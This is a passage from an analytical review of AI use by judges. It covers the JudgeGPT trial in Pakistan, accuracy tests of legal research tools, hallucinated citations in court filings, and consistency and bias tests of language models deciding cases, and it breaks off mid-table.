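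In the follow-up survey, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges find for themselves, which could make its benefits and any harms look smaller.

American courts offer little training of this kind. Of the federal judges Jaitley and colleagues surveyed, 61% said their court administration had provided no AI training or that they weren't sure whether it had. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that the National Center for State Courts knows of no state court system that requires AI training for judges.

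### More cases resolved

Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. This result is based on the first 487 judges with targeted training, who began in March 2024. It does not compare the three groups, because Pakistan's court records count cases by district, not by judge, and the researchers had them only up to the end of 2024. The judges with general training did not start until February 2025.

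For each district, Mehmood and colleagues calculated what share of the sitting judges belonged to this first group. They then estimated β in a formula that, apart from adjustments for staffing, is:

cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + β × share of judges trained (in 2024 only)

The researchers estimated β at 9,239. In the median district, about 20% of judges were in the first group, so the formula gives 0.20 × 9,239, or 1,848 more cases a year. That is 6.3% of the average district's 29,201 cases. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out any one region.

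There is reason to be cautious about this result because the comparison between districts was not randomised. Chance decided which volunteers got the tool, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Districts with many volunteers may have had keener judges or better managers, and might have resolved more cases anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between districts in earlier caseloads and staffing, which eases this concern but doesn't remove it.

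Pakistan's district courts also had an unusual year in 2024, closing 4.96 million cases, 50% more than in 2023. The formula removes the national average of this surge, but if the surge was stronger for other reasons in districts with more trained judges, the estimate attributes the difference to the tool. The summary statistics in the appendix also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a labelling mistake, or it may affect the calculation, which makes the estimate harder to interpret.

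The implied effect per judge is also very large. Mehmood and colleagues divide 9,239 extra cases a year by the 20 judges of an average district and get 462 per trained judge, or 38.5 a month, a gain of 33%. From March to August 2024, when almost all users came from the first group, the logs record about ten conversations a month per account. If these conversations explained the whole gain, each would have led to nearly four extra resolved cases. That is possible, since a judge can reuse one well-drafted order in many similar cases, but it seems more likely that something else contributed.

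The researchers' estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same 33% figure. It also includes only running costs, not the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

Even if the gain in closed cases is real, it doesn't show that JudgeGPT's answers were good. Judges with JudgeGPT reported about as many hours of legal research a week as judges without it. A judge who closes 33% more cases in the same research hours spends a quarter less time researching each one. The tool may have made the research faster, or the judge may have skipped some checks.

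### Appeals and the quality of opinions

If judges had worked faster by making worse decisions, one might expect more appeals. At median exposure, appeals fell by roughly 0.2 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of about 19. The drop is less than 1%, and it is no longer statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. These appeals go to another judge within the district courts. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence, but they can take years.

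Appeals are a poor measure of whether JudgeGPT's answers were correct. People appeal because they lost and can afford to continue. If the tool misstates the law and neither side notices, the losing side is no more likely to appeal than usual. The appeal rate could even fall while decisions got worse, if the extra cases were mostly simple ones that nobody wanted to contest.

Mehmood and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare opinions that judges had submitted as part of the course. It compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. This analysis covers only 259 judges, and a stricter test could not rule out that the tool had no effect.

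To test the grader, two Pakistani lawyers each compared 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which opinion in each pair was the later one. Excluding ties, the grader agreed with the lawyers' ratings 70.6% of the time and the lawyers agreed with each other 73.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These figures can be turned into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose that one opinion in each pair really is better, that each lawyer picks it with probability r, that the grader picks it with probability g, and that their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

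r² + (1 − r)² = 0.730, which gives r ≈ 0.84

rg + (1 − r)(1 − g) = 0.706, which gives g ≈ 0.80

On these assumptions, the grader is nearly as accurate as a lawyer. But their mistakes may not be independent. Lawyers and language models could both overrate polished prose, in which case their agreement would partly reflect a shared weakness.

Polished prose is a particular problem here because a detection program classed more of the text as AI-generated in opinions written by judges who had JudgeGPT. A grader biased towards the style of language models would favour those opinions whatever their legal merit. The published agreement rates combine all the pairs, so they don't show whether the grader agreed with the lawyers less often when an opinion contained a lot of AI text.

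The lawyers received only the two opinions, so they could notice weak reasoning or an unfamiliar precedent, but not a fact that contradicted the case file. The researchers also counted references to statutes and precedents and found no significant change with targeted training, but this count did not distinguish misused precedents from good ones.

### What judges asked

The chat logs come closer to the question of reliability, because they record what judges wanted to know. Mehmood and colleagues had a language model sort the conversations of 805 judges by task. These are the six most common, with a rough indication of what it takes to check the answer:

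| Task | Average share of a judge's conversations | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the law in general | 39.7% | Research the question |
| Improving the judge's own text | 16.7% | Reread the text |
| Writing new text | 15.2% | Compare it with the file and the law |
| Finding statutes or cases | 11.8% | Open the sources, then search for others |
| Suggesting a ruling | 7.8% | Work through the case |
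| Summarising a pasted document | 4.2% | Read the document |

Targeted training shifted use towards improving text and summarising, and away from open questions about the law. This is sensible because judges can see whether an edit changed the meaning of their own draft, but they can check an answer about an unfamiliar rule only against the sources.

Open questions, which are hard to check, made up a smaller share of trained judges' prompts, but trained judges almost certainly asked JudgeGPT more of them than the other judges did. Trained judges sent about four times as many prompts, so they would have asked fewer open questions only if the share had fallen by more than three quarters, and it still averaged about 40%. Training can therefore make each use safer on average and still increase the number of wrong answers that reach a judge.

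Some judges also used JudgeGPT for more than research. In about 18% of conversations, the judge asked it to decide, reason or write an opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. One described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked "what should be the fate of case?" Among the federal judges in the American survey, only 1.8% said they used AI to make decisions and 4.5% to inform them. The countries and tools differ, but logs also record uses that people might leave out of a questionnaire.

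Nobody scored JudgeGPT's answers. The model that sorted the conversations was given only the judges' prompts, so the analysis shows how often judges asked risky questions but not how often they received wrong answers or noticed them. The trial therefore measured neither the tool's accuracy nor the two rates that make up appropriate reliance. Estimating those rates would require grading the answers and checking which ones the judges used in their orders.

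The first step would not have taken much work, because the platform stored the conversations. If the lawyers had marked 200 randomly chosen answers to open legal questions, they would have known JudgeGPT's accuracy on such questions to within about seven percentage points. Each lawyer read almost as many opinions, 180, to check the grader.

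## How often legal AI tools are wrong: accuracy tests and recorded errors

Researchers have graded many AI tools' answers to legal questions, though nobody graded JudgeGPT's. They report error rates from about 1% to 88%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the questions, the tools and the definition of an error.

### How an accuracy test works

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate the American market. Of their 202 questions, 80 covered general points of law, 70 covered law that varies by place or has changed over time, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers registered the list publicly before the test so they couldn't later keep only the questions that made the tools look bad.

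Graders judged whether each answer was true and relevant, and then whether the sources it cited supported it. For example, it is correct to say that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The sources support this answer if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, but not if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Each answer received one of three labels:

- accurate, if it was correct and its sources supported it
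- hallucinated, if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it
- incomplete, if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citations.

An answer that covered only part of the question could still count as correct, so the test was lenient about omissions.

To check the grading, another grader scored 48 of the answers again, using only the written instructions. The two sets of labels matched in 85.4% of cases. Some matches would happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which removes them:

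kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The graders in Magesh and colleagues' study had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77, which is good for legal grading. Chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. The graders still disagreed on one answer in seven, so a gap of a few points between two tools means little.

### Results from 2024

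The highest error rates come from Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, who tested general-purpose models without a legal database. They picked federal cases at random and asked, for instance, whether a case existed, what the court had held and how the case related to another precedent. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time, with ChatGPT 3.5 and PaLM 2 in between. (Later papers usually give the range as 58–82%.)

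Most randomly chosen cases are obscure, and the models had to answer from memory. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases. The figures are good reason to distrust a 2023 chatbot on the holding of a little-known case, but they are weak evidence about a current model that can search.

Magesh and colleagues tested tools that do search, running their questions on Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024 and on Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

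| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it drew on a much smaller collection of documents and rarely gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer was wrong or badly supported almost half the time.

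Westlaw's tool had more chances to make a mistake because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, the extra length would raise a 17% hallucination rate to about 26%. So length probably explains only part of the gap in hallucination rates.

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The links led to real documents, but those documents did not always support the answer. When researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI described a real case that a different judge had decided. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had held. It also described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court in a case about federal law, which no state court can do.

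Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and then left out citations to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, it left out the citations that readers would need to check the statements most likely to be false.

### Later tests

AI products did much better in *VLAIR* (2025), a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. In July 2025 Vals AI gave the questions to ChatGPT, to three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to practising lawyers, who could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation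 for 10%.

The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi. The legal news site LawNext reported the result under the headline *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

The lawyers wrote shorter answers and often lost points for omitting something from the reference answer, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and trailed by 9 points where they were behind. Those margins would imply an overall lead of about 21 points, but the reported lead is 5 to 9, so the margins must measure something different from the overall scores.

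Vendors also had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters was among the participants, so the test can't show whether the products Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer Westlaw and Lexis products on surveys of the law in all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state has a particular programme. They took the reference answers from a survey that takes government attorneys more than six months to compile. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64% of the time.

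The two tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the reference survey, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws. Its errors were therefore mostly omissions, which are harder for a lawyer to find than a mistaken yes. (Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it, which may have lowered its score.)

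The government attorneys' reference answers were also often wrong. Afane and colleagues tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and it initially scored 83%. When they checked its apparent errors, they found that the attorneys had overlooked many laws. For example, STARA had correctly identified self-employment programmes, or laws authorising them, in five states where the attorneys had missed them. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's score to 92%, so more than half of its apparent errors were the attorneys' errors.

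The corrected score is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers did not investigate those tools' apparent errors in the same way. It may also be slightly too high, because the researchers looked for mistakes only where STARA and the attorneys disagreed. If both gave the same wrong answer, it would still count as correct.

### Where accuracy stands now

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) has the most current figures. It asks models research questions about American law and lets them search case law and the web before answering. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the items a correct answer must contain, a little over nine per question on average. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every item.

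On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 55.8%, and three other models tied for second with 55.3%. The percentages imply that the test has 208 questions, so first and second place differ by one question.

A score of 56% sounds much worse than the 80% accuracy in Vals AI's 2025 report, but the 2025 graders gave partial credit. Suppose a model includes each required item with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with 9.35 items is complete is then:

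q^9.35 = 0.558, which gives q ≈ 0.94

A model could therefore include 94% of the required items and still give a fully correct answer only 56% of the time. The omissions probably cluster in the harder questions, so the actual share of items included may be lower. Vals AI reports that models often include most of the required items but miss one or two. This could be harmless in a memo a lawyer will develop further, but in a court order the missing item may decide the case.

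Accuracy also depends heavily on the field of law. The best score on health law was 80%, compared with 45.5% on family law. Every model also did worse on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents, which are often the questions a judge would most want help with.

### When a language model grades the answers

The leaderboard covers 91 models and nearly 19,000 answers. Lawyers could hardly read so many, so Vals AI has a language model grade them. The scores therefore also depend on how reliable the grading model is.

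An experiment in Poland shows how badly a language model can grade legal work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying examination for the chamber that decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from a description of a case and need 50 of 100 points to pass. The official examining committee graded the models' judgments, and GPT-4o then graded them using criteria drawn from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

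| Model | Total from committee | Total from GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, from committee (out of 30) | Use of legal provisions, from GPT-4o (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three models, while GPT-4o would have passed them all comfortably. For the language of the two better judgments, the committee gave 7 points out of 10 and GPT-4o gave 8, but they disagreed about the law. The committee found that the judgments cited provisions that don't exist and real ones that had nothing to do with the case. The committee members at first thought the judgments looked valid, and noticed the faults only when they read closely.

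The grading model in Mehmood and colleagues' trial did better, but it only had to choose the better of two opinions. A grader can do that fairly well and still be unable to determine whether either opinion is good enough.

The Polish experiment covers only three judgments and one grader, a model from 2024 that had to award up to 30 points for a criterion as broad as the use of legal provisions. The result shows why a grading model needs to be tested by having experts score a sample of the same answers. It doesn't discredit Vals AI's leaderboard, because a grader is less likely to err when it checks whether an answer mentions a particular statute.

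### Contamination and stale scores

A test's questions and answers may be in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated score partly measures memory, so it overstates how well the model will do on new questions. To prevent this, testers can write new questions or keep their questions secret. Vals AI, for example, withheld its 2025 questions from the vendors.

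On the multiple-choice part of the Polish examination, GPT-4.1 with an elaborate search system answered 88.4% of questions from past papers correctly but only 74% of those in the new examination. Contamination probably does not explain the drop, because if the model had memorised the past papers, its score without search should also have fallen sharply, and it fell only from 77.9% to 72%. With a simpler search system that also used the answer options, its score rose from 80.7% to 84%.

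More likely, Karp and colleagues had tuned the elaborate system on the past papers, so it suited those questions better than new ones. The examiners told them that the new questions also differed in difficulty. With only 50 new questions, chance alone could raise or lower a score by about 12 points.

Even a sound test score goes out of date quickly. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after Magesh and colleagues tested the old one in April 2024. Yet papers, including Demir's from October 2026, still quote the study's error rates of 17% to 33%. On Vals AI's current test, a Gemini model from February 2026 gets 20.7% of the questions fully right, compared with 55.8% for the leading Gemini model in November.

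But newer models are not always better. On the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 48.1% and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, scores 28.9%. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and found a similar reversal. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

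An error rate per citation can make a tool sound safer than it is, because one document contains many citations. The models averaged about 11 per document. If errors were independent, 53% of documents would contain at least one invented citation at an error rate of 6.57%, and 13% would at a rate of 1.23%. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures. But newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

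The law also changes, so a tool that stays the same can become less accurate. When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, it gave an outdated rule that courts judge abortion restrictions by whether they impose an "undue burden". The Supreme Court had abandoned that test in 2022.

### What reaches the courts

Court records show which errors got past the people who were supposed to catch them. According to Williams, Damien Charlotin's database had logged more than 2,293 incidents by July 2026, while Demir cites a tracker with 2,203. In October 2025, Vals AI had put the number of known incidents worldwide at just over 370.

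Some of the errors began in judges' own chambers. In letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee released in October 2025, Judge Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Judge Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both judges said the rulings had gone out without the usual review.

In both cases, lawyers for the losing party, who had strong reason to read the ruling closely, noticed the errors and alerted the court. The Québec arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities also reached a court because the parties were still in dispute. People are much less likely to check a ruling if the error does not affect the outcome or the losing side has no lawyer.

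### A count without a denominator

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = filings written with AI × share that contain an error × share of those errors that a court notices and mentions

Nobody knows any of the three. The 2,293 incidents would be 0.2% of filings written with AI if there had been a million such filings, and 2.3% if there had been 100,000. Both figures leave out errors that nobody noticed.

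For the same reason, the rise from about 370 incidents to more than 2,000 in a year does not show that the tools have become less accurate. If use rises eighteenfold, as it did in the sample of federal complaints that Williams cites, and the error rate falls by two thirds, the number of errors still rises sixfold. Courts may also have started looking harder for errors. The count does show that errors keep reaching courts despite years of publicity and sanctions.

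The number of known incidents is also a poor guide to which tools are safest. Afane and colleagues report that most known incidents involve consumer chatbots, not commercial research products. The commercial products may be more accurate, but it may also be that fewer people use them, their users are more careful, or their errors are harder to spot. Commercial products do cause some incidents. In October 2026, according to Demir, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

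There is also no comparable count of the mistakes people make without AI. Liu and colleagues ran an AI citation checker on briefs filed before 2022 and found more than ten human citation errors. Without knowing how common such errors are, we can't tell whether AI has made the average filing less reliable, or by how much.

### Why invented cases are over-represented

Courts catch invented cases more easily than misread ones because a database search can show that a case doesn't exist. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools legal questions, such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable and cited real cases, but often described those cases incorrectly.

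AI tools that check briefs for errors have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked several models to find them using legal databases. All but the weakest model found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 also found more than 80% of the misquotations and misstated holdings, but weaker models found only about half. No model reliably caught wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

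GPT-5 found the most errors overall, 84%, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About one in four of Claude Opus 4.8's warnings were false alarms, but it found only 63% of the errors. Some false alarms occurred because a genuine case was missing from the free database the checkers used. A court that relied on such a checker could wrongly suspect someone of inventing a case that exists.

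These differences in detection distort the record. Suppose 1,000 filings cite an invented case and 3,000 misstate a real one, and courts notice half of the inventions but only a tenth of the misstatements. The database would list 500 inventions and 300 misstatements, although misstatements are three times as common. Misused real authorities already appear in about 42% of the matters in the tracker that Demir cites, so they may well be more common than invented ones.

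Missing authorities almost never appear in records of AI errors. None of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted was an omission, and a court that notices an omission usually cannot tell what caused it. If a judge overlooks a controlling precedent because a research tool missed it, the order looks like any other mistaken order, and a higher court can reverse it without learning that AI was involved.

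## Testing without an answer key: repeating the question and changing the facts

A tester can catch some of a system's errors by comparing its answers with one another, even when a legal question has no agreed answer. If a program recommends bail for a defendant and then opposes it on the same facts, one of the recommendations must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### What inconsistent answers prove

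*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general method. The tester chooses questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known rule. For example, the chances that a defendant will attend court and will miss it must add up to 100%. If the system's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

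The number of contradictions sets a minimum for the error rate. Suppose a tester asks a system 100 yes-or-no questions twice, and the two answers differ on 20 of them. Each of those 20 pairs contains one wrong answer, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong. The other 80 pairs could all be right or all be wrong. If d is the share of pairs that differ, then:

d/2 ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − d/2

Here d is 20%, so the error rate is between 10% and 90%. If the system had never contradicted itself, d would be zero and the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. For instance, a program that opposes bail for everyone is perfectly consistent. A system that is always right must be consistent, but consistency doesn't show that a system is right.

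A system can contradict itself and still do better than people would without it. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero by rotating or mirroring the board, which makes no difference to the game. In a few positions, this changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. At least one estimate in each of these pairs was badly wrong, but the program still plays chess far better than any human.

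### Asking the same question again

The simplest test is to repeat a question word for word. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented. They summarised the facts and each side's best arguments, changed the names so that models would not recognise the cases, and asked three models 20 times which side should win. They set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness in their choice of words, to zero.

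Even so, Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why, but the servers may carry out the same arithmetic in a slightly different order each time, which would change the rounding.

These percentages depend on the number of repetitions, because a single different answer out of 20 made a question count as unstable. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, 20 attempts will include it at least once 64% of the time, but two attempts will differ only 9.5% of the time. A judge who asks a question twice and gets the same answer has therefore learned little about how stable the answer is.

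These contradictions may not prove errors. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in how much weight each argument received. Where the law leaves room for judgment, both answers may be defensible. But the contradiction shows that something other than the law and the facts decided the outcome. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench after he decided a hard custody question by tossing a coin.

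Claude 3.5 was the most stable model, but GPT-4o was slightly more accurate despite being unstable on four times as many questions. Both were barely better than chance, agreeing with the real court 52.9% and 53.9% of the time, respectively.

These models are now two years old, and newer ones are much steadier on simple tasks. Google researchers measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get all four variants right four times each.

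If errors occurred at random, the fall would have been much larger. A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual figure is higher because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions, which also makes errors harder to find by asking again.

Without an answer key, repeating the question would have exposed almost none of the errors made by the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It was wrong on about 2.2% of single tries. On four tries at the same question, it would be right every time in 97.5% of cases, wrong every time in 2.1%, and right on some tries and wrong on others in only 0.4%.

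Changing the question would have worked better than repeating it. In most of the four-variant groups where one of the top 12 models made a mistake, it failed on only one variant and got the other three right on every try. The percentages are a poor guide to how models perform in legal research, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

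### Rewording the question

Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording changed whether a model's answer was correct for up to 23% of questions, and that up to 47% of the sets of reworded questions received conflicting answers. Results were better in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), where five recent models gave the same verdict on at least nine out of ten reworded moral dilemmas, though ten dilemmas are too few for a precise rate.

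Most results on legal questions are for small models. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reworded the question in about 30 European human rights cases without changing the facts or the legal authority. The verdict changed in 14% to 23% of cases, depending on the model. If each case has one right answer, the formula above implies that at least 7% to 12% of the verdicts were wrong.

Rewording can also produce false alarms, because a small change may alter the meaning. Replacing "may" with "must" in a statute, for example, turns a power into a duty. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), people checked 967 apparent contradictions and found that only 62% were real faults. If the same were true of the 20 conflicting pairs in the earlier example, only about 12 would be real, and the minimum error rate would fall from 10% to 6%. The same study found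 that ordinary tests with an answer key detect more faults overall, although metamorphic tests found some that those tests missed.

A model can give the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated or reworded. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models to classify 30 items in contracts, 12 times each, under varying conditions. A small Qwen model gave the same answer all 12 times on 19 items, and was wrong on two of them.

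### Making the defendant's record worse

Some changes to the facts should move an answer in only one direction. A longer criminal record, for instance, should never improve a defendant's chance of bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the records of 1,560 people from the COMPAS data and asked whether each should get bail. They made ten altered versions of every record by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanor and a felony. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

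The model made 11 decisions about each person, so the 78 contradictions prove only 78 errors in 17,160 decisions, or less than 0.5%. The real error rate was probably much higher, because the test cannot detect a mistake that the model makes on every version of a record, such as wrongly refusing someone bail in all 11.

The number of contradictions a tester finds also depends on which facts the tester rewords. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording one randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. A tester who can't see inside a commercial product would have to find that fact by trial and error.

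Developers can also improve a system's score on one check without making it more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the chance that an event would happen and the chance that it would not. The two estimates should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of cases the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. Telling GPT-4 to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but the share of reworded questions that received clearly different forecasts rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If courts published a fixed list of checks, vendors could tune their products to pass them.

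There is some evidence that more consistent systems are also more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared consistency with accuracy on forecasts and found a strong correlation for certain checks, partly because better models do better on both. A court could therefore use such checks to decide which of two tools deserves a closer look, but could not convert the results into an accuracy rate.

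### Changing facts that should not matter

A program that always gives the same answer passes any test in which the answer should stay the same. To catch it, a tester also has to make a change that should alter the answer. *Judge AI*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, uses both kinds of test. It reran an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal by an army chief who had supported forces that committed war crimes.

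The relevant change was the precedent. Half of the judges received an earlier ruling under which the defendant was guilty only if he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes, and half a ruling that did not require this. The irrelevant change was the defendant's character, which does not affect whether he aided the crimes. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal.

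GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent but not with the defendant's character. The human judges gave the precedent little weight and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with newer models and a more ordinary case. A passenger hurt in a car accident is owed $750,000 for pain and suffering. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses a looser standard, which points to the state where both parties live. Posner and Saran varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic.

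GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case chose it 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

A score of 52% could come from random guessing or from a firm preference. Nebraska law was correct in half of the versions, so a judge who always favored full compensation for the passenger would have scored 50%. Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's standard leaves judges some discretion, so some of the departures may not be errors.

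Testers have to agree on which facts are irrelevant, and this can be difficult. Remorse has no bearing on whether someone aided a crime, but it may be a good reason for a shorter sentence.

Other tests have found that irrelevant details do affect language models. Sierra Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for two human biases. One is a tendency to think better of people's character because someone has wronged them. The other is the halo effect, in which one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, colours unrelated judgments. Liu ran each prompt until a model had given ten usable answers, and compared the averages with published results for people:

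| Change to the story | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks the student's iPad | Student's moral character rated 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
| The employer accused of discrimination is prestigious | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
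| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

The models were at least as biased as people towards victims and mostly less biased by prestige. But their answers to identical prompts varied so much that ten runs are too few to measure some of these effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The largest award must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary one added up to only about $243 million. Without that one award, the average award against the prestigious company would have been about 1.9 times the average against the ordinary one, instead of 3 times. A tester who changes a fact therefore also has to repeat the original question, to see how much the answers vary when the facts stay the same.

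### Changing the advocate

In a real case, one side may have a better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much this matters when a language model acts as judge. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models of varying quality wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Another model then received the facts and one argument from each side, and picked a winner. They tested 20 models or settings as judges in about 24,000 trials.

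Chance decided which advocate argued which side, so every advocate had strong and weak cases equally often. A judge unaffected by the quality of the arguments should have found for each advocate about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from an even split:

persuadability = |wins of first advocate − wins of second advocate| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is 50/200, or 0.25, which is the difference between a 75% win rate and 50%.

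Across all pairings, the more successful advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge (the highest figure in the results table corresponds to 70%). The lower end partly reflects luck, because the formula counts any gap between two advocates as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pairing, the more successful advocate would win about 54% of the time on average even if the judge ignored the arguments. The effect was clearer when the strongest advocate faced the weakest and won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

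Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests. In one, they reversed the order of the two arguments, which should make no difference. In the other, they had the model decide without hearing any arguments, then gave it the same case with an argument for the losing side only. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Model acting as judge | Strongest advocate's win rate against weakest | Result changed when the order was reversed | Decision changed after a one-sided argument |
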